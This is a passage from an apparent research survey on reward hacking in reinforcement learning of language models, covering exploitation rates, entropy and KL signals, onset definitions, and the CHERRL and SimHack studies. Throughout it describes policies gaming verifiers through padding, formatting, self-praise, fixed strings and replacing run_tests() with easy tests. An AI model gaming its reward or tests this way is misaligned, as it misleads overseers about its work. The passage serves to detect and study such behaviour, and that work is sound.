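exploitation rate = weight of newly met criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly met criteria

If the verifier newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 24 of them, the rate is 60%. Requiring all three models to agree makes the estimate conservative.

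With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose about as much for medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the smaller one.

The rate can rise because false credits become more common or because genuine improvements become rarer. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, so genuine progress had stopped by then. The false credits were of three main kinds, in roughly equal numbers: answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that left a required point unstated, and answers that covered the right topic without making the specific claim. These proportions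 hardly changed during training, so reading early false credits would have shown which mistakes would become more common.

#### Length growth with a weak and a strong verifier

In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, medical answers became 4.1 times as long and science answers 2.4 times as long. With GPT-OSS-120B, medical answers became 2.8 times as long and science answers 1.6 times. Answers grew longer with both models, but the resulting policies differed in quality. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316.

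In the run with the stronger verifier, medical answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the panel models compared the trained policy with the starting model, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

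The rubrics may be responsible. Criteria that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalized errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This differs from a verifier accepting a wrong answer, because the verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer.

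Longer answers also contained more incorrect claims. Among answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The additional errors seem to have come mainly from making more claims. Errors per claim could therefore look stable in a log while errors per answer rise. These are correlations, and each setting had only one training run.

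Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software calculates how much less probable those answers are under the policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure was best within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training verifier's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. Length growth didn't explain the result, because answers grew most in the runs where this measure stopped improving.

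### Logging the feature that the verifier overrates

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gave judges known biases. It treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Under this model, reward hacking is an increase in the average bias during training. The training log doesn't separate bias from quality, but software can count the features that trigger the bias, such as headings, cited items, invented context or repeated sentences.

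These counts can show a change that is hard to see in average length. Suppose a step contains 256 answers averaging 400 tokens, and headings add 60 tokens to an answer. If the share of answers with headings rises from 10% to 30%, the average length rises by only 12 tokens, about as much as it varies by chance. The number of answers with headings rises from about 26 to 77, much more than the five or so it typically varies by chance.

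A variant of Su's reformatting test can help researchers choose these features before training. They take wrong answers from the starting policy, change one feature at a time, and measure how much the verifier's acceptance rate rises. A program that only inserts headings or bullet points is safer for making these changes than a language model, which might correct the answer. The prepared explanations in the audit by Arunkumar and colleagues serve the same purpose for irrelevant content.

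A feature such as length or formatting may become more common because it makes answers better, rather than because it exploits the verifier. In a GRPO run, the average advantage of answers with the feature shows whether they receive higher rewards than other answers to the same questions. Checking whether those rewards are justified requires correctness labels for a sample of answers. The verifier is overrating the feature if it accepts wrong answers that have it more often than wrong answers that don't.

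*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used correctness labels to check for padding. One of its rewards was for writing at least three lines of reasoning, which a policy could do with filler. But correct answers had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 compared with 5.51) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic (63% compared with 51%). The paper concludes that the simplest kind of padding had not occurred, though subtler kinds remained possible.

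*Rubric Dropout* (2026) records, every 20 steps, the share of all rubric criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects. Unlike the exploitation rate, this share includes false credits from earlier in training, so it shows how many have accumulated.

Once the reward penalizes a feature, a decline in that feature no longer shows that the policy has stopped exploiting the verifier. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* added a length-based reward to address overlong replies, and the policy learned other exploits.

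## Entropy, KL divergence and reward spread during an exploit

Counting headings or cited items helps only if someone already suspects that the model is exploiting them. Policy entropy, KL divergence and the spread of rewards within groups can change even during an exploit that nobody anticipated, because training software calculates them from token probabilities and rewards alone. But they also change during ordinary learning, and averaging can hide an exploit until nearly all responses use it.

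### When reinforcement raises entropy and when it lowers it

At each position in an answer, the policy has a probability π(a) for every possible next token a, and the entropy at that position is −Σ π(a) ln π(a). Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived how a small update changes this quantity. A language model computes its probabilities from scores called logits. If an update changes the logit of token a by Δz(a), then to first order

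change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δz(a))

The covariance is positive when the logits that rise most belong to tokens that were already likely. In methods such as GRPO, the change in a token's logit is proportional to its advantage. According to the project's summary in verl's *Recipe* (2025), likely tokens with a high advantage therefore reduce entropy, while rare tokens with a high advantage increase it.

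A rare exploit falls into the second group at first. Suppose the policy chooses at the first token between an exploit, with probability p, and an ordinary attempt. Raising the exploit's logit by a small amount δ changes the entropy of this choice by

p(1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/p) · δ

which is positive while p is below one half and negative above it. The entropy of the choice climbs from 0.056 nats when p is 1% to 0.693 at 50%, and is back at 0.056 at 99%.

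*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler rule for rewards of 0 and 1: training only on accepted answers lowers entropy, and training only on rejected answers raises it. A rare exploit is an exception because, in the two-option example, reinforcing it raises entropy until the exploit makes up half of the answers.

Researchers disagree about how well the covariance formula fits real runs. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance and the change in entropy matched exactly in their experiments. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally weak correlations between the same quantities under several settings, perhaps because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent and practical runs use another optimizer. The formula explains why an exploit can raise or lower entropy, but it does not reliably predict the change at a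 particular step.

### What averaging does to the curve

The log shows one average over all the sampled text, and there are two common ways to calculate it. The following example is arithmetic, not a measurement. Ordinary answers have 400 tokens at 0.3 nats each, and the exploit is always the same 5 tokens. The policy chooses between them at the first token, and nothing else about the exploit is uncertain. If s is the exploit share and h(s) is the entropy of the choice, the average over all tokens is

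(120·(1 − s) + h(s)) / (400·(1 − s) + 5·s)

where 120 is the total for an ordinary answer, 400 × 0.3. The alternative is to average within each answer first and then across answers, which gives

(1 − s)·(0.3 + h(s)/400) + s·h(s)/5

The last column of the table shows the KL divergence if the starting model produced the exploit once in 1,000 answers and ordinary answers have drifted by 0.01 nats per token.

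| Exploit share | Mean length | Entropy of the choice | Entropy over all tokens | Entropy per answer | KL over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 399.6 | 0.008 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 396.1 | 0.056 | 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 360.5 | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.277 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 202.5 | 0.693 | 0.300 | 0.220 | 0.024 |
| 90% | 44.5 | 0.325 | 0.277 | 0.089 | 0.141 |
| 99% | 9.0 | 0.056 | 0.140 | 0.014 | 0.762 |

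When exploits make up half of the answers, the mean answer length has halved, but the entropy averaged over all tokens has barely moved. One ordinary answer has as many tokens as 80 exploits, so ordinary answers determine this average until they are nearly gone. If entropy is averaged within each answer first and then across answers, it has fallen by more than a quarter. A flat entropy curve is therefore reassuring only if one knows how the software averaged it.

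The initial rise doesn't show up in either average because it happens at a single position and hundreds of other positions dilute it. Logging the entropy of the first few tokens separately could reveal it, provided that ordinary answers begin similarly.

Papers differ in which average they use. In *VIMPO*, Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) average per answer, as do Yang and colleagues. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a token-level average for the term that encourages entropy in verl, a widely used training library. Kang and colleagues also trained with verl, so knowing the library isn't enough to tell which average a published curve shows.

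Some exploits should raise entropy visibly. Huang and colleagues trained policies that wrote long strings of meaningless text as well as single characters. If each token in such a string is equally likely to be any of 50 possibilities, its entropy is ln 50, or 3.9 nats. When 400-token strings like this make up 10% of answers, average entropy rises from 0.30 to 0.66 nats by either method. If the policy later settles on one string, entropy falls again.

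### Entropy in runs without an exploit

Falling entropy is normal. Cui and colleagues saw it drop sharply early in training in all their runs that did nothing to maintain it. They fitted the relation between entropy H and the score R on downstream tests as

R = −a·e^H + b

with constants a and b for each setting. According to this formula, the score rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. In a healthy run, then, a fall in entropy accompanies progress.

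In an independent example, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 54,000 mathematics problems with accurate rewards, using two versions of GRPO. Entropy fell almost continuously in both, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54% to 80.4% in one and 79.6% in the other. Entropy stayed higher for much of the run in the version that first averages the loss within each answer. Each version was run only once, but the results show that the loss formula can change the level of entropy without much effect on accuracy.

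Even near-zero entropy doesn't necessarily mean that a policy has failed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO training method brought entropy close to zero early on, but its 7-billion-parameter policy still finished at 71.0% on MATH-500. Across the methods compared, the ranking by final accuracy didn't match the ranking by entropy.

Clipping alone can also change entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the limit on increases in a token's probability lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases raises it. Neither a rise nor a fall in entropy is therefore specific to exploits. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that when the answers to a question have similar gradients and rejected answers dominate the update, training makes all the sampled answers less likely, including the accepted ones. The lost probability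 goes to answers the policy did not sample, which can raise entropy by spreading probability over more answers.

Some runs control entropy directly. Clip-Cov, a method by Cui and colleagues, leaves some of the tokens with high covariance out of the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training, reports a run in which Clip-Cov kept entropy falling slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64. EntroPIC continually adjusts the weights of accepted and rejected answers to steer entropy towards a target. If this works during an exploit, entropy stays near the target and any disturbance would appear in the size of the adjustment, so the run should log that too.

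#### How little has been measured during an exploit

Hardly any papers plot entropy while a policy exploits a model-based verifier, so the rise and fall described above remains mostly a prediction. The closest evidence comes from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which plots entropy, length and accuracy through several collapses, but its rewards came from the policy's own outputs, without a verifier. In two of the runs that based the reward on token-level entropy, coding accuracy peaked at about 15% and then fell to about 13%, while answers shrank to under 1,400 tokens. Because these runs rewarded the policy based on entropy, their entropy curves can't show how entropy behaves when the reward comes from a separate model.

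### KL divergence during a takeover

The evidence on KL divergence is more direct. In the run by Zhao and colleagues, KL divergence surged as answers collapsed to a few tokens. In the example above, it is 10% higher than at the start when 10% of answers are exploits, more than twice as high at 50%, and 76 times as high at 99%. It changes before the token-averaged entropy does, but most of the surge comes late.

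In the example, the total KL divergence over a whole answer rises from 4 nats to about 6.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 3 to 10 nats as a healthy range for this total and warns about sudden spikes. An alarm with a fixed limit of 10 nats would therefore miss the exploit, which only the speed of the rise could reveal.

KL divergence also rises when a policy learns without exploiting the verifier. When Kang and colleagues compared three settings of their training method, the policy that learned fastest also moved much further from the reference model than the slowest one. Stronger settings kept the divergence nearly flat, but accuracy stayed close to that of the slowest policy. KL divergence therefore measures how much the policy has changed, not whether it has become more accurate.

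#### How strong a penalty would have to be

A penalty on drift flattens the KL curve and can also hold back the exploit. Kang and colleagues use a standard result for the best policy under such a penalty: the probability of each option is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(Q/β), where Q is the expected reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Applied to the choice between an exploit and an ordinary attempt, this puts the exploit's share at one half when

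β = (Q_exploit − Q_ordinary) / ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

where p₀ is the exploit's share under the reference model. Suppose that share is one in 1,000, and the verifier accepts the exploit 90% of the time and ordinary attempts 20% of the time. The formula gives 0.7/6.9, or about 0.10, which is ten times the weight that Zhao and colleagues used. At a weight of 0.04, exploits would eventually make up more than 99.9% of answers. On easier questions, where ordinary attempts pass 80% of the time, a weight of 0.014 would be enough to keep the share at one half.

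These figures assume that training has converged and that ordinary attempts don't improve. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which makes them larger relative to the penalty, so the penalty would need a higher weight. The calculation mainly shows that typical penalty weights are too small to stop an exploit that earns far more than ordinary attempts.

KL penalties have had mixed results in experiments. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored answers to school mathematics questions from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags, and the judge's score rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty prevented excessive exploitation. In the runs of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that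 rewarded token-level entropy, a KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse but changed its form from answers that ran to the length limit to very short ones.

The limit that Moya and colleagues proved for corrections based only on the training record applies to such penalties too.

### Why KL divergence can fall again

Once all responses in each group receive the same reward, only the KL penalty still affects the updates. It pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and the KL divergence falls.

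In a small experiment described in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. The reward was minus the distance between the answer's length and 20 characters, and the penalty weight was 0.001. Within the first 1% of the dataset, the policy began filling every answer with random numbers up to the limit of 256 tokens. The rewards became equal, and their average and standard deviation went flat. KL divergence had risen steeply by then, but it soon dropped and stayed around 0.05 for the rest of the run.

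Mukherjee calls this reward hacking, but the reward formula penalizes long answers heavily, so the policy had become stuck at a poor reward. The run also used no language model as a verifier. The mechanism still carries over to other runs, as does the observation that KL divergence can fall without any recovery in the reward.

During an exploit, the reward would partly counteract the KL penalty. If the policy drifts back towards ordinary attempts, some groups again contain both accepted and rejected answers. In a group of seven accepted exploits and one rejected attempt, each exploit gets an advantage of +0.38 and the attempt gets −2.65, which pushes the policy back towards the exploit. KL divergence can presumably fall most easily through changes that keep the answers acceptable to the verifier, such as a switch to another exploit that the starting model produced more often. A drop in KL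 divergence after a surge therefore doesn't show that the policy has stopped exploiting the verifier. Runs without a KL penalty, such as those by Huang and colleagues, lack this downward pull on KL divergence.

### Uniform groups and the spread of rewards

When rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation in a large group is √(m(1 − m)), where m is the share of answers the verifier accepts. The standard deviation is greatest when m is one half. On hard questions, where the verifier accepts 20% of answers at first, an exploit that spreads raises the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.50, then lowers it towards zero if the verifier always accepts the exploit. A policy that improves from 20% to nearly 100% without exploiting the verifier produces the same curve.

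The number of uniform groups also depends on how consistent the verifier is. Five of the seven judges in the study by Lyu and colleagues always chose their most probable next token, so they should always give the same string the same verdict on a given question. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted "{" on 69% of problems. If a policy answered every question with "{", this judge would accept all eight copies on about 69% of questions and reject all eight on the rest, so every group would be uniform even though the average verifier reward would be only about 0.69.

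The other two judges sampled their verdicts at random, so copies of one string could receive different marks. One of them accepted "{" on 63% of problems. If its verdicts were independent, only 2.5% of groups would receive identical marks once every response was "{". The true figure would probably be higher, because the judge may accept "{" more often on some problems than on others.

An intermediate mean reward with almost no spread within groups is a useful sign of a possible exploit. If the policy had the same independent 69% chance of success on every question, every answer would get the same reward in about 5% of groups. A mean reward of 0.69 with so little spread therefore means that the outcome depends on the question and hardly at all on the individual answer. This can happen without an exploit if the policy always solves some questions and never solves the others, but it also happens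 when the policy answers every question with the same fixed string and the verifier is consistent.

Reward spread is zero both when the verifier accepts every answer in a group and when it rejects them all, so it helps to count these groups separately. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a 7-billion-parameter run in which accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Answers had grown to the length limit, and the share with a boxed result fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates around that time had no variation in reward to learn from, probably because nearly every answer failed. Judged by reward spread alone, this run would look the same as one in which the verifier accepted everything.

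When a verifier gives graded scores, however, the policy can keep learning from tiny differences between them. If seven answers score 0.99 and one scores 0.98, the standard deviation is only about 0.003. GRPO divides by it, so the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65, apart from the effect of a small constant that software often adds to the divisor. The size of the advantages is a better guide in such a run, because the raw spread of rewards suggests that learning has stopped.

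Software that discards uniform groups, as DAPO does, has to sample 1/(1 − u) groups for each one it keeps, where u is the share of groups that are uniform. That is about 3 when the verifier accepts 95% of answers in groups of eight, and 100 when 99% of groups are uniform. Steps therefore take longer during an exploit, even if the reward spread looks normal after filtering, unless the answers have also become much shorter.

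#### An exploited verifier and a mastered task

Near the end of a successful run, the policy solves almost every question, the reward approaches 1 and most groups have uniform rewards. The curves look the same when an exploit has taken over completely and the verifier always accepts it. Combining more curves doesn't remove the ambiguity in general, because the proof by Moya and colleagues about what a monitor can detect also covers entropy and KL divergence. Uniform groups can also come from an easy part of the task, as in the run by Arunkumar and colleagues in which the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps.

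Question difficulty can still help distinguish an exploit from mastery. A policy that is mastering a task should usually reach uniform accepted groups on easy questions first, while an exploit that ignores the question can produce them on easy and hard questions at about the same time. Sorting the questions by difficulty before training, as Lyu and colleagues did, would make it possible to log uniform accepted groups on hard questions separately. On their hard set, the starting model was right 16.6% of the time. At that rate, a group of eight correct answers would come up less than once in a million groups, whereas a policy that always solved the question would produce one every time.

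A sudden rise in the number of groups in which the verifier accepts every answer to such questions would be a good reason to read those answers. If the policy gives the same string in response to different questions, it has not mastered the task. If it writes full solutions, they have to be checked for correctness to tell whether it has.

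## The training step at which exploits appear

An exploit usually spreads slowly before it becomes dominant, so it doesn't appear at a single step. Researchers have to choose a threshold for its onset, and the step they report depends on that choice as well as on the run.

### Definitions of onset

*SimHack*, the study of coding tasks, uses the simplest definition of onset, which is the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are exploits. This threshold is easy to find on a curve, but the exploit is already spreading fast by the time training reaches it.

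Lyu and colleagues used a much lower threshold, a rise of five percentage points. They measured the rise from the start of training so that the judge's initial errors would not count as an exploit.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* combines two conditions. The paper introduces CHERRL, a training environment in which the reward is a language-model judge's ordinary score plus a bonus for some chosen feature, such as a closing phrase. Onset is the first step at which both of these hold:

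- The average reward exceeds the average ordinary score by at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
- At least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the answers with a reward of 0.99 or more show the feature.

The researchers averaged both quantities over five neighbouring steps and tried all 12 pairs of thresholds. The reference onset is the most common result across the pairs, with ties going to the earlier step. The paper also reports the interval from the earliest onset to the latest. A narrow interval means the exploit spread so quickly that the choice of thresholds hardly mattered.

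In the main runs the bonus was 0.5, so the gap between reward and ordinary score is half the share of answers that received the bonus. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to 16% of answers, and a gap of 0.12 to 24%. The definition doesn't require the ordinary score to fall, so a CHERRL onset shows that a feature has spread, but not necessarily that quality has dropped.

#### The same run under two definitions

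An experiment that rewarded the use of one word illustrates how much the definition matters. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used GRPO to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one that reasoned before answering and one that answered directly. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses, and the researchers added half a standard deviation to the score of every response that contained "absolutely". The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the word.

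| Step | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 70 | 19 | 96 |
| 100 | 95 | 96 |

Fitting an S-shaped curve between these points gives approximate onsets. If onset means a five-point rise, it falls near step 26 with reasoning and step 55 without it. If it means half of all responses, it falls near steps 51 and 80. Changing the definition moves both onsets by about 25 steps, almost as much as the difference between the two models.

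Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that thinking models seem to exploit a flawed reward sooner. The reasoning model did so even though it used the word less often at the start, with about 5 rewarded examples among the 512 responses per step, compared with about 15 for the other model. If onset were roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as the earlier finding suggests, the reasoning model would have started later, so that relationship may not hold when comparing different kinds of policy.

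The evidence is limited to one run of each model. The reward came from a preference model, not a verifier with a reference answer, and a response that contains "absolutely" can still be good.

### Onsets with a known bias in the judge

An ordinary judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. CHERRL avoids this problem by adding one known bias at a time. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores each answer against a rubric. The same model, with a different prompt, then checks whether the answer has the feature that the bias favors and awards a bonus if it does. Because the software records the two results separately, the researchers can see how much of the reward comes from the bias.

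They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, HealthBench for medical questions and VerInstruct for following instructions. On each set they tried four biases, which favoured certain words, a certain layout, a warm tone or self-praise. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings:

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Reference onset | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
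| HealthBench | Certain words, such as "feel free" | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words, such as "empower" | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy did not exploit the bonus for tone on VerInstruct or the bonus for layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in the time available. For example, a polite closing phrase is unusual in an instruction-following task.

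#### Features that go with real success

The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the feature was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any onset. An answer counts as successful if its ordinary score is above 0.5. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.3/0.7), or about 0.58. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

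Exploitation tended to start earlier when the ratio was higher. The CHERRL researchers attribute this to the fact that training reinforces whole answers. A feature that often occurs in good answers becomes more common as the policy learns to write them, while a feature that occurs mostly in poor answers is held back by their lower scores.

The rank correlation between the odds ratio and the onset step is −0.83. With six runs, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Both late onsets involve self-praise, so they are not really independent evidence.

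The effect also seems too small to explain the whole delay. If half of the answers without self-praise succeed, an odds ratio of 0.57 means that about 36% of the answers with it succeed. Even if each success were worth a full point, self-praise would lose 0.14 points on average and earn a bonus of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.36. That is about 70% of the gain from a feature with no link to success, yet the onset of self-praise on HealthBench came five to seven times later than the other two onsets. The comparison doesn't control for the features' starting frequencies, so self-praise may simply have been rarer at first.

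#### After the onset

Self-praise appeared latest of the three exploits but lowered the HealthBench score the most. After training on HealthBench tasks, the policy scored 47.4 on that benchmark without a bonus, 43.2 with a bonus for tone, 44.4 with one for certain words and 36.1 with one for self-praise. When the policy trained on VerInstruct, the self-praise bonus also led to the lowest score on IFBench, a test of instruction following. These scores come from one run per setting.

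Exploits also spread at very different speeds after their onset. With the bonus for certain words on HealthBench, the feature's prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. With the bonus for layout on VerInstruct, the smoothed prevalence took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. The layout was probably harder to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of 300 attempts and the others in at least 95%. The slow spread explains why the interval for this onset is 142 steps wide.

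The researchers repeated two settings with smaller and larger bonuses:

| Setting | Quantity | Bonus 0.3 | Bonus 0.5 | Bonus 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, certain words | Reference onset | 133 | 91 | 70 |
| HealthBench, certain words | Prevalence reaches 20% | 139 | 93 | 80 |
| VerInstruct, layout | Reference onset | 316 | 301 | 262 |
| VerInstruct, layout | Prevalence reaches 20% | 171 | 171 | 169 |
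| VerInstruct, layout | Prevalence reaches 30% | 311 | 311 | 312 |

A larger bonus clearly led to earlier exploitation in the first setting. In the second, the reference onset came 54 steps earlier, although the feature spread at nearly the same pace. The definition of onset may explain this. The gap between reward and ordinary score is proportional to the bonus, so if the thresholds stayed the same, the gap would reach them with fewer answers having the feature when the bonus was larger.

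The reference onsets are used to test an automatic detection agent, described in a later section. To check the onsets, five of the paper's authors labelled 120 answers from four of the runs without knowing which step each came from. They agreed closely on whether the feature was absent, emerging or dominant (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that people can recognize the features consistently, but it doesn't establish the exact step at which a feature first appears.

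### Repeated runs and the training recipe

The step at which exploits appear can differ between runs with the same settings. *SimHack* measured this variation across 325 runs on LeetCode programming problems, covering 33 combinations of policy, question order and training settings. The policies were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and the runs produced more than 19.3 million answers.

The exploits in these runs took advantage of weak code tests, not a language model's judgment. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program but didn't show its code. A policy could define its own version with easy tests and earn full reward for a wrong program. In the other 20 runs, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the question, for instance by storing their answers. Either trick can work on many questions, as can the opening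 phrases that fool a language model. But tests usually return the same verdict each time, so the results may not carry over to a judge that accepts an exploit only some of the time.

The label "exploit" is also broader here than in most of the runs described so far. In the first group, a correct program counts as an exploit if the policy added a harmful version of run_tests(), so even when half of the answers are exploits, some of those exploits may still solve the problem.

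Qwen3-4B had learned the run_tests() trick in other researchers' earlier experiments. It used or attempted the trick in 0.09% of answers before training, and was exploiting the tests within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of those 200-step runs, about 79% of its answers to evaluation questions passed only its own tests. Another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests, so SimHack's broader label would have covered about 93% of answers.

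#### What moves the onset

In SimHack's runs, policies that hardly exploited the tests before training sometimes reached the threshold sooner than policies that had exploited them more often. Even with the same starting policy, the order of the questions, the learning rate and the number of answers per question all changed the onset.

Sampling more answers per question tended to make exploits appear at an earlier step, presumably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. However, each step then uses more answers. With 16 questions per step, going from 16 to 64 answers per question raises the total per step from 256 to 1,024, so an exploit would have to appear in less than a quarter as many steps to have taken fewer answers overall.

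Exploits also appeared earlier when easy questions came first than under many other orders. This order groups the hard questions later in training, when few correct answers compete with an exploit for reward. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies learned exploits on hard questions but not on easy ones.

#### Predicting the onset before a run

The paper's main contribution is a simulator, also called SimHack, that estimates the onset without training the policy in question. For each question, it stores the probability of a correct answer, an exploit and any other answer. A simulated step works as follows:

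1. The simulator selects the questions scheduled for that step and draws answers from their stored probabilities.
2. It calculates rewards relative to the other answers in each group, as GRPO does.
3. It updates the probabilities for every question, including those not selected. A rewarded exploit on one question can therefore make exploits more likely on others.

The researchers estimated the strength of these influences between questions from a few real runs. They used ten runs of the smaller policy to predict the onset for the larger one under eight recipes, with 100 simulations per recipe. For comparison, they had trained the larger policy ten times per recipe. The simulated median onset differed from the real median by 11.3% on average.

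As a baseline, the researchers split the ten real runs for each recipe in half and used the median of one half to predict the median of the other. The average error was 23.5%, about twice the simulator's. For the recipe that put the most frequently exploited questions last, the error was 44.5%. The onset in a single run is therefore only a rough guide to when exploits will appear in the next run with the same settings.

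The recipe with a lower learning rate makes both averages look slightly better than they should. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because few or no runs reached the threshold. The researchers assign the final step to runs that don't reach it, which makes the prediction trivial. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

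Someone deciding how long a run can safely continue would care more about early onsets than about the median, so the researchers also predicted the step by which a fifth of the runs had reached the threshold. The simulator's predictions were only slightly better than predictions based on five real runs, with a loss of 0.079 compared with 0.083. This loss penalizes late predictions more heavily than early ones.

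The simulator can also help choose the order of questions. The researchers designed several orders and trained the policy with the four that looked best in simulation. On average, onset came after 96.6% more steps than with four ordinary orders. Before onset, the rate of correct answers without exploits was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. But the simulator works only for questions that appeared in the real runs used to fit it, so a new dataset requires new runs. The ten runs behind these predictions took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger policy.

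The fitted influences also suggest which exploits start a takeover. In the runs where programs had to pass only the printed examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were relatively common. Programs with stored answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. One of the questions with the strongest influence on others had a program that returned the right number for three particular inputs and zero for everything else.

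### Published onset steps

The table lists when exploits appeared in runs for which researchers reported at least an approximate step. Where the batch size is known, the last column gives that step multiplied by the number of answers per step.

| Study | Policy | Verifier or other reward | Sign of onset | Step | Answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, two seeded patterns | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Two language-model judges | Five-point rise in accepted exploits | 40–60 | 10,240–15,360 |
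| Lyu and colleagues, engineered judge | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Judge that accepts every answer without a box | Exploitation begins | 150 | 38,400 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, with reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | Preference model with a bonus for one word | Half of answers contain the word | 40–70 | 20,480–35,840 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, without reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | Same | Same | 70–100 | 35,840–51,200 |
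| CHERRL, six settings | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-27B with a bonus for one feature | Reward gap and prevalence of the feature | 68–478 | |
| Coding runs with replaceable tests | Qwen3-4B | Code tests | Policy discovers the trick | 80–100 | 20,480–25,600 |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | VerifyRM, 1.5 billion parameters | Reward jumps and test accuracy falls | about 120 | |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench score peaks | 200 | |
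| Huang and colleagues, WebInstruct-Verified | Qwen2.5-7B | Rules, then a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model | Reward and GPT-4o's score separate | about 200 | 1.6 million |
| Huang and colleagues, Skywork-OR1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | Same | 400 | 3.3 million |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | Same | about 450 | 3.7 million |
| Su | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | Score on unseen questions starts to climb | about 400 | |
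| Liu and colleagues | Three policies | Judges that reason before scoring | Gold score starts to climb faster | 700–1,000 | |

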